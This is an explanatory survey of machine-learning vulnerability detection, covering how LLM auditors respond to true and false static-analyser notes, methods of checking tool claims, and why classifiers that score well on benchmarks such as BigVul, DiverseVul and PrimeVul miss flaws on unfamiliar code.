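An LLM auditor that receives a static analyser's output is in the same position as a person using an automated aid. In an October 2026 preprint, Liu and Gao tested how such auditors respond to correct and incorrect notes. They used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions from the PrimeVul dataset, each pair showing a function before and after a security fix. They collected 16,572 audits from eleven configurations of models by DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI.

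Liu and Gao's own analyser listed the risky operations in each function, such as array accesses and divisions. For each operation, it noted which checks protect it on every path and what the function fails to guarantee. Liu and Gao then changed only these notes, keeping the code and the task the same. The table shows the six conditions, using `get_value` as an example. The last column gives the number of functions in the main set of 187 pairs to which each condition applied.

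| Notes given to the auditor | What they would contain for `get_value` | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 374 |
| All true notes | Everything the analyser reports | 374 |
| True notes on operations affected by the fix | In the unfixed version, that nothing rules out a negative index | 189 |
| True notes on other operations | Nothing, as the function has only one risky operation | 183 |
| False assurance (unfixed versions only) | That an earlier line checks `index >= 0` | 83 |
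| False alarm (fixed versions only) | That nothing rules out a negative index | 97 |

Correct notes did not significantly improve accuracy. Showing all of them raised it by about 0.02 in the two configurations tested, and showing only the notes on the affected operations raised it by 0.06 for deepseek-chat, a DeepSeek model with its built-in reasoning mode switched off.

False assurances had a larger effect. The share of vulnerable functions that deepseek-chat detected fell from 75% with true notes about the affected operations to 64% with false assurances about the same operations. The detection rates of glm-5.2 and kimi-k3 each fell by 19 percentage points, the largest drop in the study. But some models' rates didn't fall at all, and the results for a single model varied between sets of functions. When Liu and Gao pooled all the sets on which they had run deepseek-chat and qwen-plus, each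 model's rate fell by 8 points, which is probably a better guide to the typical effect than the maximum of 19.

The true notes on an unfixed function often identify the missing check. These losses therefore measure the difference between a correct warning and a false assurance. The harm from a false assurance may be smaller when measured against an audit without notes.

False alarms, by contrast, did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations, and deepseek-chat even cleared more of the fixed functions with a false alarm (79%) than with true notes (67%). Its answers show that this was because it usually responded to an alarm about a missing check by going to the operation, finding the check and rejecting the alarm. When it was given an assurance, it more often repeated the claim as fact and moved on to other operations. By a conservative count, it disputed 80% of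 the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

In a separate request that asked only whether each claim matched the code, deepseek-chat refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. The main problem seems to be that the model does not compare claims with the code unless asked, although Liu and Gao note that proving that a check is missing may also be somewhat harder than finding one that exists.

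Accuracy alone is a poor measure of this deference. Qwen-plus flagged 77% of the functions when it had true notes on the affected operations, so it had little room to respond to a false alarm, and on the main set false assurances hardly affected it. On another set they cost it 11 points. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moves a model's answers towards the note's own claim:

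Δ<sub>assurance</sub> = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

Δ<sub>alarm</sub> = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

A = Δ<sub>assurance</sub> − Δ<sub>alarm</sub>

The researchers measured the effect of false assurances on unfixed functions and of false alarms on fixed ones. When A is positive, the model follows false assurances more than false alarms. If false notes only made a model more or less willing to flag code in general, A would be about zero. After defining the measure on four configurations, the researchers wrote down their hypothesis and then tested seven new models. A averaged 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24) and was positive for six of the seven. On average, false assurances moved answers towards "safe" by 0.11, and false alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by 0.06. About a third of the asymmetry therefore comes from false alarms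 backfiring, and the rest from models accepting false assurances.

The auditors saw single functions, at most 150 lines long in the main set, and could not open other files or run tests. The prompt asked every model to reason step by step, but most ran with their built-in reasoning mode switched off, and none came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Liu and Gao also invented the false notes, so the study does not measure how often a real analyser would mislead an auditor. The notes concerned individual operations and did not include an overall verdict. Liu and Gao cite an experiment on verdicts by Shahriar and colleagues, who gave eight models cues such as a remark that an automated analysis had marked a function "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE". The cues swayed all eight, mainly by making them more or less willing to flag code.

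### Checking the tool's claims separately

Liu and Gao first tried to solve the problem by changing the audit prompt. The most promising change presented each assurance as a claim to verify, and it raised detection under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the main set. However, they had chosen this wording from several because it did best on those same functions. On 192 new pairs, the gain shrank to 7 points and was no longer significant. A team that tests a few prompts on its own examples and keeps the best one can easily overestimate its benefit in the same way.

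Printing the source line next to each note did not help against false assurances, even though the line contradicted the note. Removing all assurances did not help either, and it lowered detection by 10 points when the notes were true.

The method that worked uses two requests. In the first, the model compares each claim with the code, quotes the deciding lines and marks the claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear. In the second, it audits the function with the refuted claims listed separately. For `get_value`, the list would contain the claim that an earlier line checks `index >= 0`. On 300 pairs that Liu and Gao had not used before, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%, without reducing detection when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, detection rose from 78% to 84% under false assurances and fell by 5 points with true notes, but neither change was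 significant.

Some of the gain from separate verification may come from the test's design. On those 300 pairs, deepseek-chat detected only about 60% of the vulnerable functions with true notes, less than with false notes and separate verification. This is probably because each false assurance concerned an operation involved in the flaw, so the list of refuted claims pointed the auditor to the right place. A real analyser's wrong guarantees will often concern harmless operations, and refuting those would not help the auditor find a flaw.

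Separate verification can also reject correct warnings. When deepseek-chat checked the analyser's true notes, it wrongly refuted 2% of the assurances but 45% of the concerns about missing guarantees. A team could therefore verify only the assurances and pass the concerns on unchanged, though Liu and Gao did not test this. The 45% is also consistent with the filters that dismissed real findings during alert triage. A model that readily refutes alarms will refute some true ones, which leads to missed vulnerabilities, as deference to assurances does.

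### Explanations, and deciding before seeing the answer

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations keep people from over-relying on a tool. As Liu and Gao summarise it, explanations of an AI's recommendation can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the task alone. An explained alert can meet that condition because it names a line and a suspected mistake, but a "safe" label rarely does, because verifying it requires searching the whole function and often its callers. DeepVulGuard explained only its alerts, and 42% of the developers' comments on the explanations called them too wordy. One developer usually stopped reading after a line or two.

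There is better evidence for asking people to form their own judgement before they see the tool's answer, which researchers call a cognitive forcing function. According to Liu and Gao, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, found that such functions reduce over-reliance. Kunar tested the idea on rare targets. In one condition the aid's marks appeared with the mammogram, and in another participants searched the image first. Searching first reduced misses overall without increasing false alarms. When participants could choose whether to use the aid, few did, so making it optional is not a good substitute.

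Tufano and colleagues draw the same conclusion for code and recommend showing an automated review only after the reviewer has finished a manual one. This order rules out any time savings, but reviewers in their experiment saved no time anyway. The benefit is less clear for LLM auditors. When Liu and Gao had deepseek-chat audit a function before it saw the notes, true notes became slightly more useful, with a gain of 5 points in accuracy, but the model was hardly better at resisting false assurances.

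Training and accountability may also help. *Check the box!*, a study of personnel selection, cites flight-simulator experiments in which people relied less on automation when they were responsible for overall performance. People in these experiments also performed better when instructors had told them about automation bias and encouraged them to verify the system. Crews of two were as prone to the bias as individuals. Requiring two people to approve each change may therefore add little protection if both see the same "safe" label first.

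Having reviewers decide before they see the tool's verdict works only where somebody reads the code anyway, as in the review of each proposed change. If a team runs a classifier over 100,000 existing functions so that people don't have to read them, no reviewer forms a judgement that the verdict could influence. The team can still have people read a small random sample of the functions labelled safe, as long as they don't see the label until they have decided whether each function is vulnerable.

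## How much accuracy is lost on unfamiliar code?

Researchers usually measure the loss by testing a classifier on withheld examples from its own dataset (self-testing) and then on code from elsewhere. They report large drops, but unfamiliar code is only one cause. The second test set often contains a smaller share of vulnerable functions, and its labels may be more accurate. Many papers also emphasise F1 or accuracy, which can fall sharply while recall stays the same or rises.

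### The first tests on real projects

In 2020, Chakraborty and colleagues tested four published classifiers. Three of them, including VulDeePecker and SySeVR, had been trained largely on artificial or simplified code, and their developers had reported F1 scores of about 85%. The fourth, Devign, had been trained on the video library FFmpeg and the emulator QEMU. The researchers ran the trained models on ReVeal, their new dataset of 18,169 functions from the Chromium browser and the Debian Linux distribution, and also ran the first three on FFmpeg and QEMU. F1 fell by an average of 73% in relative terms, which would reduce an F1 of 85% to about 23%.

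The models also missed far more vulnerabilities. VulDeePecker's published precision and F1 imply a recall of about 84%, but it found only 14% of the vulnerable functions in ReVeal. SySeVR's recall fell from about 88% to 16%.

Chakraborty and colleagues then retrained the models on some of the real functions and tested them on the rest. The average F1 was still 54% below the published scores, which came from easier tests. Unfamiliar code can't explain this gap, because the random split put functions from the same projects into both the training and the test data.

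Comparing the original and retrained models on the same functions shows the effect of unfamiliarity more clearly. On the ReVeal dataset, retraining improved the F1 of VulDeePecker, SySeVR and Devign but did not always reduce misses. SySeVR's recall rose from 16% to 40%, VulDeePecker's stayed at 14%, and Devign's fell from 37% to 27%.

In 2023, Chen and colleagues separated the effect of new projects more cleanly. They merged their dataset, DiverseVul, with five earlier ones and trained eleven kinds of model on the combined data. In one experiment they split the functions at random, and in another they kept 95 whole projects out of the training data. CodeT5 Small, a language model pretrained on code, found 42% of the vulnerable functions in the random test set but only 7% in the unseen projects. Its F1 fell from 45% to 9%. None of the ten language models found more than 13% of the vulnerabilities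 in unseen projects, even though they had trained on hundreds of other projects. An older graph-based model found 18%, but it also flagged 12% of the safe functions.

*VulDec* (Grasso, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) quotes the DiverseVul result as a fall in F1 from 0.472 to 0.110. The 0.472 is the score of NatGen, the best model on the random split, but the original table gives NatGen's score on unseen projects as 0.093.

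*Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that resembles a scan of an entire program. The dataset, Real-Vul, includes every function in the codebases of ten projects. Its test set has 1,110 known vulnerable functions and 913,249 others. LineVul, a fine-tuned CodeBERT classifier, had 96% precision and 84% recall on BigVul, a collection of C and C++ functions from open-source repositories. On Real-Vul, its precision was 1%, and its F1 fell from 90% to 2%. DeepWukong had the largest drop in F1, 91 percentage points, but the researchers had also changed its training data from artificial to real code.

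LineVul's recall rose to 90% on Real-Vul. This is weak evidence that it can find vulnerabilities in unfamiliar code, because Real-Vul's vulnerable functions come from BigVul and LineVul had probably seen many of them in training. In a stricter test, the researchers retrained the models on earlier fixes and tested them on later ones. LineVul's recall then depended almost entirely on the mix of vulnerable and other functions in the training data. It was 0%, with 99% accuracy, when the training data kept the real proportions, and 99%, with 11% precision, when it had equal numbers of each.

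Some of these figures are inconsistent. The study reports an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 51%, close to chance, for the model with 99% recall. But a model that finds 99% of the vulnerable functions and flags only about 1% of the others must have an AUROC of at least 98%. Real-Vul is therefore better evidence that scores can vary widely than it is for any exact percentage.

### Independent tests since 2025

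*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2025) introduces BenchVul, a test set for comparing models trained on different datasets. It covers the 25 weakness types that MITRE ranks as most dangerous, with 50 vulnerable functions and their fixed versions for each type. Language models wrote examples for types with too few real ones. Independent reviewers judged 92% of a sample of 275 pairs to be correct. Since half of the functions are vulnerable, random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

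Li and colleagues trained and tested UniXcoder, another language model for code, on BigVul, where its accuracy was 77.6%. On BenchVul, its accuracy was 51.9%. It caught 91% of the vulnerable functions there but also flagged about 87% of the fixed ones, so it could barely tell them apart. Grasso and colleagues quote a fall from 0.70 to 0.49 on independent tests, but Li and colleagues emphasise the UniXcoder result.

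Li and colleagues also assembled a training set, TitanVul, with 38,863 vulnerable functions and their fixes. They merged seven public datasets, removed duplicates and had language-model agents check whether each change fixed a vulnerability. UniXcoder trained on TitanVul scored 58.4% on withheld TitanVul data but 76.7% on BenchVul.

Lu and Lagaisse (2025), in *From Lab to Reality*, tested classifiers on newer vulnerabilities. Their VentiVul dataset covers 200 CVEs in Linux and Chromium that became public from May 2025 onwards, later than the classifiers' training data. Of its 13,326 functions, 263 (about 2%) are vulnerable. LineVul and an older graph-based classifier had F1 scores between 3.5% and 8.7%. Recall varied widely between models, and F1 is a poor guide to it here because a program that flagged every function would miss no vulnerabilities but still have an F1 of about 4%.

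*Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* (2026) reports a smaller test, in which simple models were trained on FFmpeg and tested on QEMU. The area under their precision-recall curve was 0.42–0.44, compared with about 0.64 on a random split. An auditor who read the 10% of QEMU functions with the highest scores would find about 10% of the vulnerable ones, the same share as by choosing functions at random. These models used only code measurements and tokens, so larger models may transfer better.

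Programming language also matters, although the evidence is less direct. In *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026), GPT-4o's detection score was 0.89 for C and 0.82 for C++ but 0.63 for Java, while LineVul did better on Java than on C and C++. Some tools in that comparison examined patches rather than single functions, so the scores do not measure how much recall a function classifier loses in a new language.

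The table shows the main results. The result before each arrow is from the study's own test on familiar code, and the result after it is from the independent test. Recall figures marked "about" are calculated from other published scores.

| Dataset | Model and training data | Independent test | Main score | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReVeal (2020) | VulDeePecker, simplified code | Chromium and Debian | F1: 85% → 12% | about 84% → 14% |
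| ReVeal (2020) | SySeVR, simplified code | Chromium and Debian | F1: 85% → 10% | about 88% → 16% |
| DiverseVul (2023) | CodeT5 Small, six merged datasets | 95 unseen projects | F1: 45% → 9% | 42% → 7% |
| Real-Vul (2024) | LineVul, BigVul | Ten whole codebases | F1: 90% → 2% | 84% → 90% |
| BenchVul (2025) | UniXcoder, BigVul | 25 weakness types | Accuracy: 78% → 52% | not given → 91% |
| BenchVul (2025) | UniXcoder, TitanVul | 25 weakness types | Accuracy: 58% → 77% | not given → about 71% |
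| VentiVul (2025) | LineVul and a graph-based model, older datasets | Linux and Chromium flaws from May 2025 | F1: 3.5–8.7% on the new flaws | varied widely |
| FFmpeg to QEMU (2026) | Simple models, FFmpeg | QEMU | Precision-recall area: 0.64 → 0.42–0.44 | about 10% in the top-scoring tenth |

### How much of the drop is due to unfamiliar code?

A lower base rate, meaning a smaller share of vulnerable functions, can cause a large drop in F1 by itself because it reduces precision but not recall. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, precision is rb / [rb + f(1 − b)]. On Real-Vul, LineVul had a recall of 90% and an accuracy of 89%, which implies a false-positive rate of about 11%. The table below keeps recall and the false-positive rate fixed and changes only the base rate.

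| Share of functions that are vulnerable | Precision | F1 | Vulnerabilities missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 90% | 10% |
| 6%, as in BigVul | 34% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.12%, as in the Real-Vul test | 1% | 2% | 10% |

A low F1 on a realistic dataset therefore does not mean that the model misses more flaws. But the base rate explains only part of the drop. LineVul's precision on BigVul was 96%, far above the 34% in the middle row, so the model must also have flagged a much larger share of safe functions on Real-Vul.

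The precision, recall and false-positive rates published for DiverseVul imply that about 7.9% of the functions in the random test set were vulnerable, compared with 3.6% in the unseen projects. If only that share had changed, CodeT5 Small's recall would have stayed at 42% and its F1 would have dropped from 45% to about 34%. Its F1 actually dropped to 9%, so the lower share of vulnerable functions accounts for roughly 11 of the 36 points lost, and the other 25 must have another cause.

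Part of that remainder depends on the threshold for flagging a function. In the unseen projects, CodeT5 Small flagged a smaller share of both vulnerable and safe functions, and its false-positive rate fell from 3.9% to 1.8%. A lower threshold would have recovered some of the missed vulnerabilities. Chen and colleagues also trained a version that gave more weight to errors on vulnerable functions. It found 17% of the vulnerabilities in the unseen projects with a false-positive rate of 3.2%, whereas the ordinary model had found 42% on the random split at a similar rate. Unseen projects therefore made it harder for the model to distinguish vulnerable from safe functions, which probably caused most of the loss of recall.

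Label quality affects the scores too. Chen and colleagues manually checked random samples of functions labelled vulnerable and found that 60% of these labels were correct in DiverseVul and 25% in BigVul. Many of the mislabelled functions were harmless but had changed in the same commit as the real fix. If 40% of the "vulnerable" labels are wrong, a perfect classifier would have a measured recall of 60%, because every harmless function it correctly did not flag would be counted as a miss.

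Moving from noisy to clean labels can raise a model's score if it was right where the labels were wrong, or lower it if the model had learned to reproduce the labelling errors. In the DiverseVul experiment, the random and unseen-project test sets used the same labelling methods, so label quality is unlikely to explain the drop in recall from 42% on the random set to 7% on unseen projects.

The drop in accuracy from BigVul to BenchVul is harder to interpret because the labels, weakness types and programming languages all changed at once. Li and colleagues checked the effect of language by repeating the test on only BenchVul's 230 pairs of C and C++ functions. The BigVul-trained model's accuracy rose only from 51.9% to 55.2%, so the other languages explain little of the drop from 77.6%. The scores do not show how much of the rest comes from better labels and how much from unfamiliar flaws.

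### Does better training data narrow the gap?

Li and colleagues argue that poor training data cause much of the problem and that careful selection can correct it. Among the public datasets they compared, those with more accurate labels generally produced better models. UniXcoder scored 52% on BenchVul after training on BigVul, 62% after DiverseVul and 69% after CleanVul, whose labels are about 91% accurate. It scored 65% after training on all the public datasets combined, without the strict selection used for TitanVul, and 77% after training on TitanVul, which is smaller but cleaner.

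More varied and realistic training examples also help. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, adding DiverseVul to the earlier datasets improved F1 on unseen projects for ten of the eleven models, and CodeBERT's recall rose from 5% to 11%. *Software Vulnerability Detection Using a Lightweight Graph Neural Network* (2026) reports that a model trained on artificial examples did better on real code as real functions made up more of its training data.

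BenchVul is probably an easier test than TitanVul, which would explain why the TitanVul model's score rose from 58.4% to 76.7% on unfamiliar code. BenchVul's flaws are recognisable within one function, people checked them, and language models wrote some of the examples. TitanVul is much larger and relies on automatic checks, so it probably contains more ambiguous pairs. Models trained on other datasets improved in the same way. On the C and C++ part of BenchVul, a model trained on PrimeVul scored 70.6%, compared with 54.9% on PrimeVul itself.

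Self-test accuracy can therefore be misleading in either direction. The BigVul model scored much higher on its self-test than on BenchVul, while the TitanVul model scored lower. Self-tests also can't reliably rank training sets. UniXcoder scored 59.5% on its self-test when trained on VulnPatchPairs, another public dataset, and 58.4% when trained on TitanVul, but on BenchVul the VulnPatchPairs version scored 52.3% and the TitanVul version scored 76.7%.

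Higher accuracy also does not guarantee fewer misses. On the C and C++ part of BenchVul, the TitanVul model had the highest accuracy, 73.0%, but found only 55.7% of the vulnerable functions, while the PrimeVul model found 81.6%. The TitanVul model was more accurate because it raised fewer false alarms, flagging about 10% of the fixed functions compared with about 40% for the PrimeVul model. A team that can't read that many alerts may prefer the TitanVul model, but it would miss more than twice as many vulnerable functions.

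The same conflict appears in Real-Vul. Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues added harmless, unused code to the training examples to stop models from relying on particular words. LineVul's F1 rose from 20% to 46%, but its recall fell from 99% to 65%. The researchers considered this an improvement, and it would be for a team overwhelmed by false alarms. But a team that treats "safe" labels as final would miss 35% of the known vulnerabilities instead of 1%.

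Good data do not help every model. CodeBERT trained on TitanVul found only 2.4% of BenchVul's vulnerable functions, with an accuracy of 50.4%. A longer training history does not reliably help either. *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog* (2025) reports on models trained on the vulnerabilities known up to a given year and tested on later ones. As the training history grew, LineVul's precision and recall showed no significant trend in Linux, OpenSSL or the document library Poppler. But with so few years to compare, the statistical test could easily have missed a modest improvement.

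Li and colleagues got their highest score, 87.4%, by adding artificial vulnerabilities to TitanVul. The same system of language-model agents wrote both these examples and the artificial part of BenchVul. For hard-coded credentials, such as passwords in source code, the merged public datasets contained only 21 real examples, so at least 29 of BenchVul's 50 vulnerable functions of this type must be artificial. Accuracy on this type rose from 60% to 83% with the added examples. The researchers removed duplicates, but the model may still have benefited from the examples' shared style, so the 87.4% is weaker evidence about unfamiliar code than the 76.7% achieved without the added examples.

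Even that 76.7% does not measure performance on new projects, because the training and test data can contain different functions from the same project. Li and colleagues drew TitanVul and the real part of BenchVul from the same seven public datasets and removed individual functions that appeared in both. Chen and colleagues ran a stricter test that kept whole projects out of the training data. The highest recall any model reached on the unseen projects was 22%, and that model also flagged about 8% of the safe functions.

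## Why do classifiers that score well on benchmarks miss vulnerabilities elsewhere?

Training only fits a classifier to the labels, so any feature of the code that correlates with them helps, even one unrelated to the flaw. Suppose 20% of the functions from one project are labeled "vulnerable", compared with 2% elsewhere, and that project's function names all start with `net_`. A model that gives a higher score to any function containing `net_` makes fewer errors in training and on a random test set, which contains functions from the same project. In a new project without the prefix, a vulnerable function doesn't get the higher score and may fall below the threshold.

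Researchers call such a feature a shortcut or a spurious correlation. Arp and colleagues give the example of an intrusion detector trained on attacks that mostly came from one network region, which may learn to recognise a range of addresses instead of an attack. They found spurious correlations in 20% of the 30 leading security papers they examined.

### High scores from word counts

In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2025) tested how well a model performs without information about the structure of the code. They counted the words in each function and trained a gradient-boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, on the counts alone. The model cannot distinguish `index >= 0` from `0 >= index` because both give the same counts, although only the first check keeps negative numbers out of `get_value`. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop.

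The last column of the table shows the F1 score of a program that flags every function, calculated from the share of vulnerable functions.

| Dataset | Labelled vulnerable | Best published F1 | F1 from word counts | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 4.5% | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Devign (FFmpeg and QEMU) | 47.9% | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

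On BigVul, a classifier using only word counts came within 10 points of the best detector. On Devign, accuracy is more informative than F1, because flagging every function as vulnerable gives about the same F1 as the classifiers achieved. Word counts reached 63% accuracy there and the best detector 68%, while calling every function safe would give 52%. On DiverseVul, word counts were almost useless, so the best model must have used something other than word counts.

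The experiment shows that a classifier can score well on BigVul without recognising vulnerabilities. Risse and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove that the published detectors use the same shortcuts.

### Harmless changes to the code

A classifier that responds to the flaw itself should give the same answer after a function is rewritten in a way that doesn't change its behaviour. Risse and Böhme (2023) tested this in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*. They fine-tuned six classifiers, including CodeBERT and UniXcoder, on Devign and then rewrote the test functions in various ways that left the flaws in place.

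Accuracy fell by only 2.5 points on average, but some changes cost certain models much more:

| Change to the test functions | Accuracy lost, depending on the model |
|---|---|
| Adding white space | Under 1 point on average |
| Renaming the function or its parameters | About 1 point or less |
| Reordering the parameters | 2.3 to 10.6 points |
| Pasting in other training code as a comment | 2.1 to 11.5 points |
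| Defining and calling an extra function with no effect | 1.8 to 18.1 points |

A comment does not affect how a program runs, so a model that changes its prediction because of one is using something other than the flaw. Renaming functions and parameters had little effect, which suggests that these models did not depend much on those names. But the rewritten functions still contained their project's data types and calls to its helper functions, which can also reveal where the code came from.

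Most of the additional errors on Devign were false alarms, and average recall hardly changed. But some models missed more vulnerabilities. VulBERTa's miss rate rose by about 10 points. On a second dataset, built for VulDeePecker, GraphCodeBERT's miss rate rose by 15 points.

Risse and Böhme then tried to repair the models by rewriting the training functions too. Using the same kind of change in training and testing recovered 69% of the lost accuracy on Devign. When the changes differed, accuracy was 3.2 points below the original level, a larger loss than with no rewritten training data. Training on a random mixture of changes recovered part of the loss. A developer can therefore make a classifier robust to variations they anticipate, but a new project may differ from the training data in other ways.

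### Telling a vulnerable function from its fix

Patched pairs test the opposite requirement, that a classifier's prediction should change when the flaw is removed. Risse and Böhme built VulnPatchPairs, a dataset of 26,200 functions, from Devign's vulnerable functions and their fixed versions. The table gives the average accuracy of the six models.

| Training data | Tested on ordinary Devign functions | Tested on patched pairs |
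|---|---|---|
| Devign | 65.7% | 43.4% |
| Patched pairs | 55.9% | 59.8% |

A model that always gives the same answer for the vulnerable and fixed versions of a function is right about one of them, so it scores exactly 50%. The Devign-trained models scored between 29% and 53%. A score well below 50% would mean that a model often flagged the fixed version as vulnerable and cleared the vulnerable one. Fixes usually add code, so a model that associates length with vulnerability could do this, but Risse and Böhme did not test that explanation. Their published error rates also do not match the accuracy figures, so it is safer to conclude that the models could not recognise the fix than that they systematically mislabelled both versions.

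Training on pairs improved the models' results on pairs but worsened them on ordinary functions. Wrong labels also limit the score any model can reach on these pairs. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) checked 50 functions labelled vulnerable in VulnPatchPairs and judged only 36% of the labels correct. A perfect detector would call both versions of a mislabelled function safe and be marked wrong on one, so its accuracy would be 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5, or 68%. In their own check of Devign, Risse and Böhme found 68 of 100 labels correct, which would put the limit at about 84%.

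Ding and colleagues built the PrimeVul dataset to reduce such errors. They count a function as vulnerable if it is the only one that a security fix changed, or if it is identified in the National Vulnerability Database. In manual checks, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% from the second were correct. The dataset has 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 others. Models train on the older code and are tested on the newest.

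In PrimeVul's paired test, a model gets credit only if it flags the vulnerable version of the code and clears the fixed one. The two versions share at least 80% of their text. StarCoder2, a seven-billion-parameter model that Ding and colleagues fine-tuned on PrimeVul, got 2.3% of the pairs right and cleared both versions in 88% of them.

As with LineVul on Real-Vul, this preference for "safe" probably comes from the training data, which contain about 32 safe functions for each vulnerable one. Giving errors on vulnerable functions more weight changed the preference, but UniXcoder still had trouble telling the two versions in a pair apart. It now flagged both versions in up to 26% of pairs, compared with 12% before. With a threshold that allowed at most 0.5% false alarms, it still missed about 90% of the vulnerable functions.

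### How newer models do on the paired test

*A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) tested newer language models on single functions from 200 PrimeVul pairs, without surrounding code. Claude Opus 4.8 got 9% of the pairs right, GPT-5.2 8%, Grok 4.3 18% and the small open model Qwen3-8B 17%, each with an uncertainty of about 5 points. GPT-4 scored 12.9% in 2024, when Ding and colleagues asked it to reason step by step. The prompts and samples differed, but the newer scores show no clear progress.

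A model can have a low pair score without missing many vulnerabilities. Cichoń and Dmitruk published all four outcomes for a larger set of 1,000 pairs, 423 of them from PrimeVul. The table's last column adds up the two outcomes in which a model missed the vulnerability, either by labeling both versions safe or by flagging only the fixed one.

| Model and test | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Only the fix flagged | Vulnerable functions missed |
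|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2, PrimeVul | 2.3% | 8.2% | 88.3% | 1.2% | 89.5% |
| GPT-4, PrimeVul | 12.9% | 54.3% | 24.5% | 8.3% | 32.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, larger set | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2, larger set | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| Grok 4.3, larger set | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.6% |
| Coin flip (expected) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

GPT-5.2 missed only 7% of the vulnerable functions, but it also flagged 84% of the fixed ones, so its low miss rate would help only a team that could review almost all the code. StarCoder2 missed nearly all the vulnerable functions for a similar reason, since neither model usually changed its answer when the flaw was fixed.

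Cichoń and Dmitruk separate recognition of vulnerabilities from a general readiness to flag code by considering a program that flags any function with probability p without reading it. Given a pair of functions, one of them vulnerable, the program flags only the vulnerable one with probability p(1 − p) and only the other one with the same probability. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives zero for any p, so a score above zero requires the code to influence the answer in the right direction. Opus 4.8 scored 15.8 points on this measure and Grok 4.3 scored 21.7. For 37 of the 68 models tested, the result was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

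The text of the functions contains some usable information. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on the models' internal numerical values. When the vulnerable and fixed versions of a function were nearly equal in length, the classifier ranked the vulnerable one higher in 78% of pairs (the median across models). When the fix removed code, the figure was 55%, close to chance. The classifier seems to have partly learned to recognize the code that fixes add, which is another shortcut.

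Pair scores are comparable only if the models receive the same input. The test in *TREAT* (2025) gives a model the vulnerable and fixed versions together. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's dataset, the fixed version is longer in 87.5% of pairs, so a model that could compare the two might call the shorter one vulnerable and usually be right.

### When the answer depends on the caller

Some functions, like the unfixed `get_value`, are vulnerable only if their callers pass in unchecked values. Risse, Liu and Böhme discuss one such flaw, CVE-2021-29599, in the machine-learning library TensorFlow Lite. The example below is a simplified version with invented callers.

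```c
int slice_size(int input_size, int num_splits) {
    return input_size / num_splits;
}

/* caller A */
n = read_number(file);
size = slice_size(input_size, n);

/* caller B */
n = read_number(file);
if (n < 1) return ERROR;
size = slice_size(input_size, n);
```

If the file contains a zero, caller A makes the program divide by zero and crash, while caller B rejects the zero first. A classifier that receives only `slice_size` gets the same text for both programs, so it must give the same answer for both and is wrong about one of them.

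Two of the study's researchers spent more than 150 hours reviewing 300 functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. They confirmed that 151 were vulnerable, and for every one they needed information from outside the function, usually the arguments that callers pass in or the behaviour of another function. They also took 90 functions labelled safe and were able to invent contexts that would make 82 of them vulnerable. In total, 233 of the 241 functions, or 97%, could not be judged conclusively in isolation.

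The criterion is strict. Many C functions crash if a caller passes an invalid pointer, so it is often easy to invent a context in which a safe function would be vulnerable. The researchers also attributed a flaw to the function if developers could have fixed it in either the function or its caller, which makes dependence on callers more common in the sample. An experienced reviewer would probably still ask for a check in `slice_size` without looking at any caller.

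A classifier that sees only an isolated function can estimate how likely it is to be used unsafely, as a human reviewer would. Suppose that 30% of the programs containing a certain function call it unsafely. The most accurate score for the function is then 0.3. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels it "safe" and is wrong in 30% of those programs, however much data it has trained on. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 catches those cases but raises false alarms in the other 70%. A score can therefore help a team decide what to read first, but a "safe" label for an isolated function can't establish that a program uses it safely, even when the code closely resembles the training data.

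### Wrong labels, copies and missing text

Like DiverseVul, most large datasets label every function that a security fix changed as vulnerable. If a developer fixes a buffer overflow by adding the buffer's size as an argument to a function, every caller of that function changes too and is labeled vulnerable, although the flaw was elsewhere. Risse, Liu and Böhme found that such knock-on changes caused 48% of the wrong labels in their BigVul sample and 66% in DiverseVul. In Devign, the most common cause was that the commit did not fix a vulnerability at all, because commits had been selected by searching their messages for security-related keywords.

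These labeling errors can teach a model to miss real flaws. A harmless caller is labeled "vulnerable" before the change and "safe" after it, so the model learns to associate the label with an irrelevant edit. Real flaws also make up a smaller share of the examples it learns from. If the test set has the same errors, repeating them raises the model's score.

Results on BigVul's pairs suggest that a classifier can score well by learning something other than how to recognise real flaws. CodeGen2.5, which Ding and colleagues fine-tuned on BigVul, got 41% of the pairs right. Manual checks found that only 25% of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels were correct in one study and 39% in another. If the labels in the pairs are no more accurate, a detector that recognised every real flaw and nothing else would get only 25–39% of the pairs right. CodeGen2.5 did slightly better than that, but the same trained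 model got only 1.2% of the pairs in PrimeVul right.

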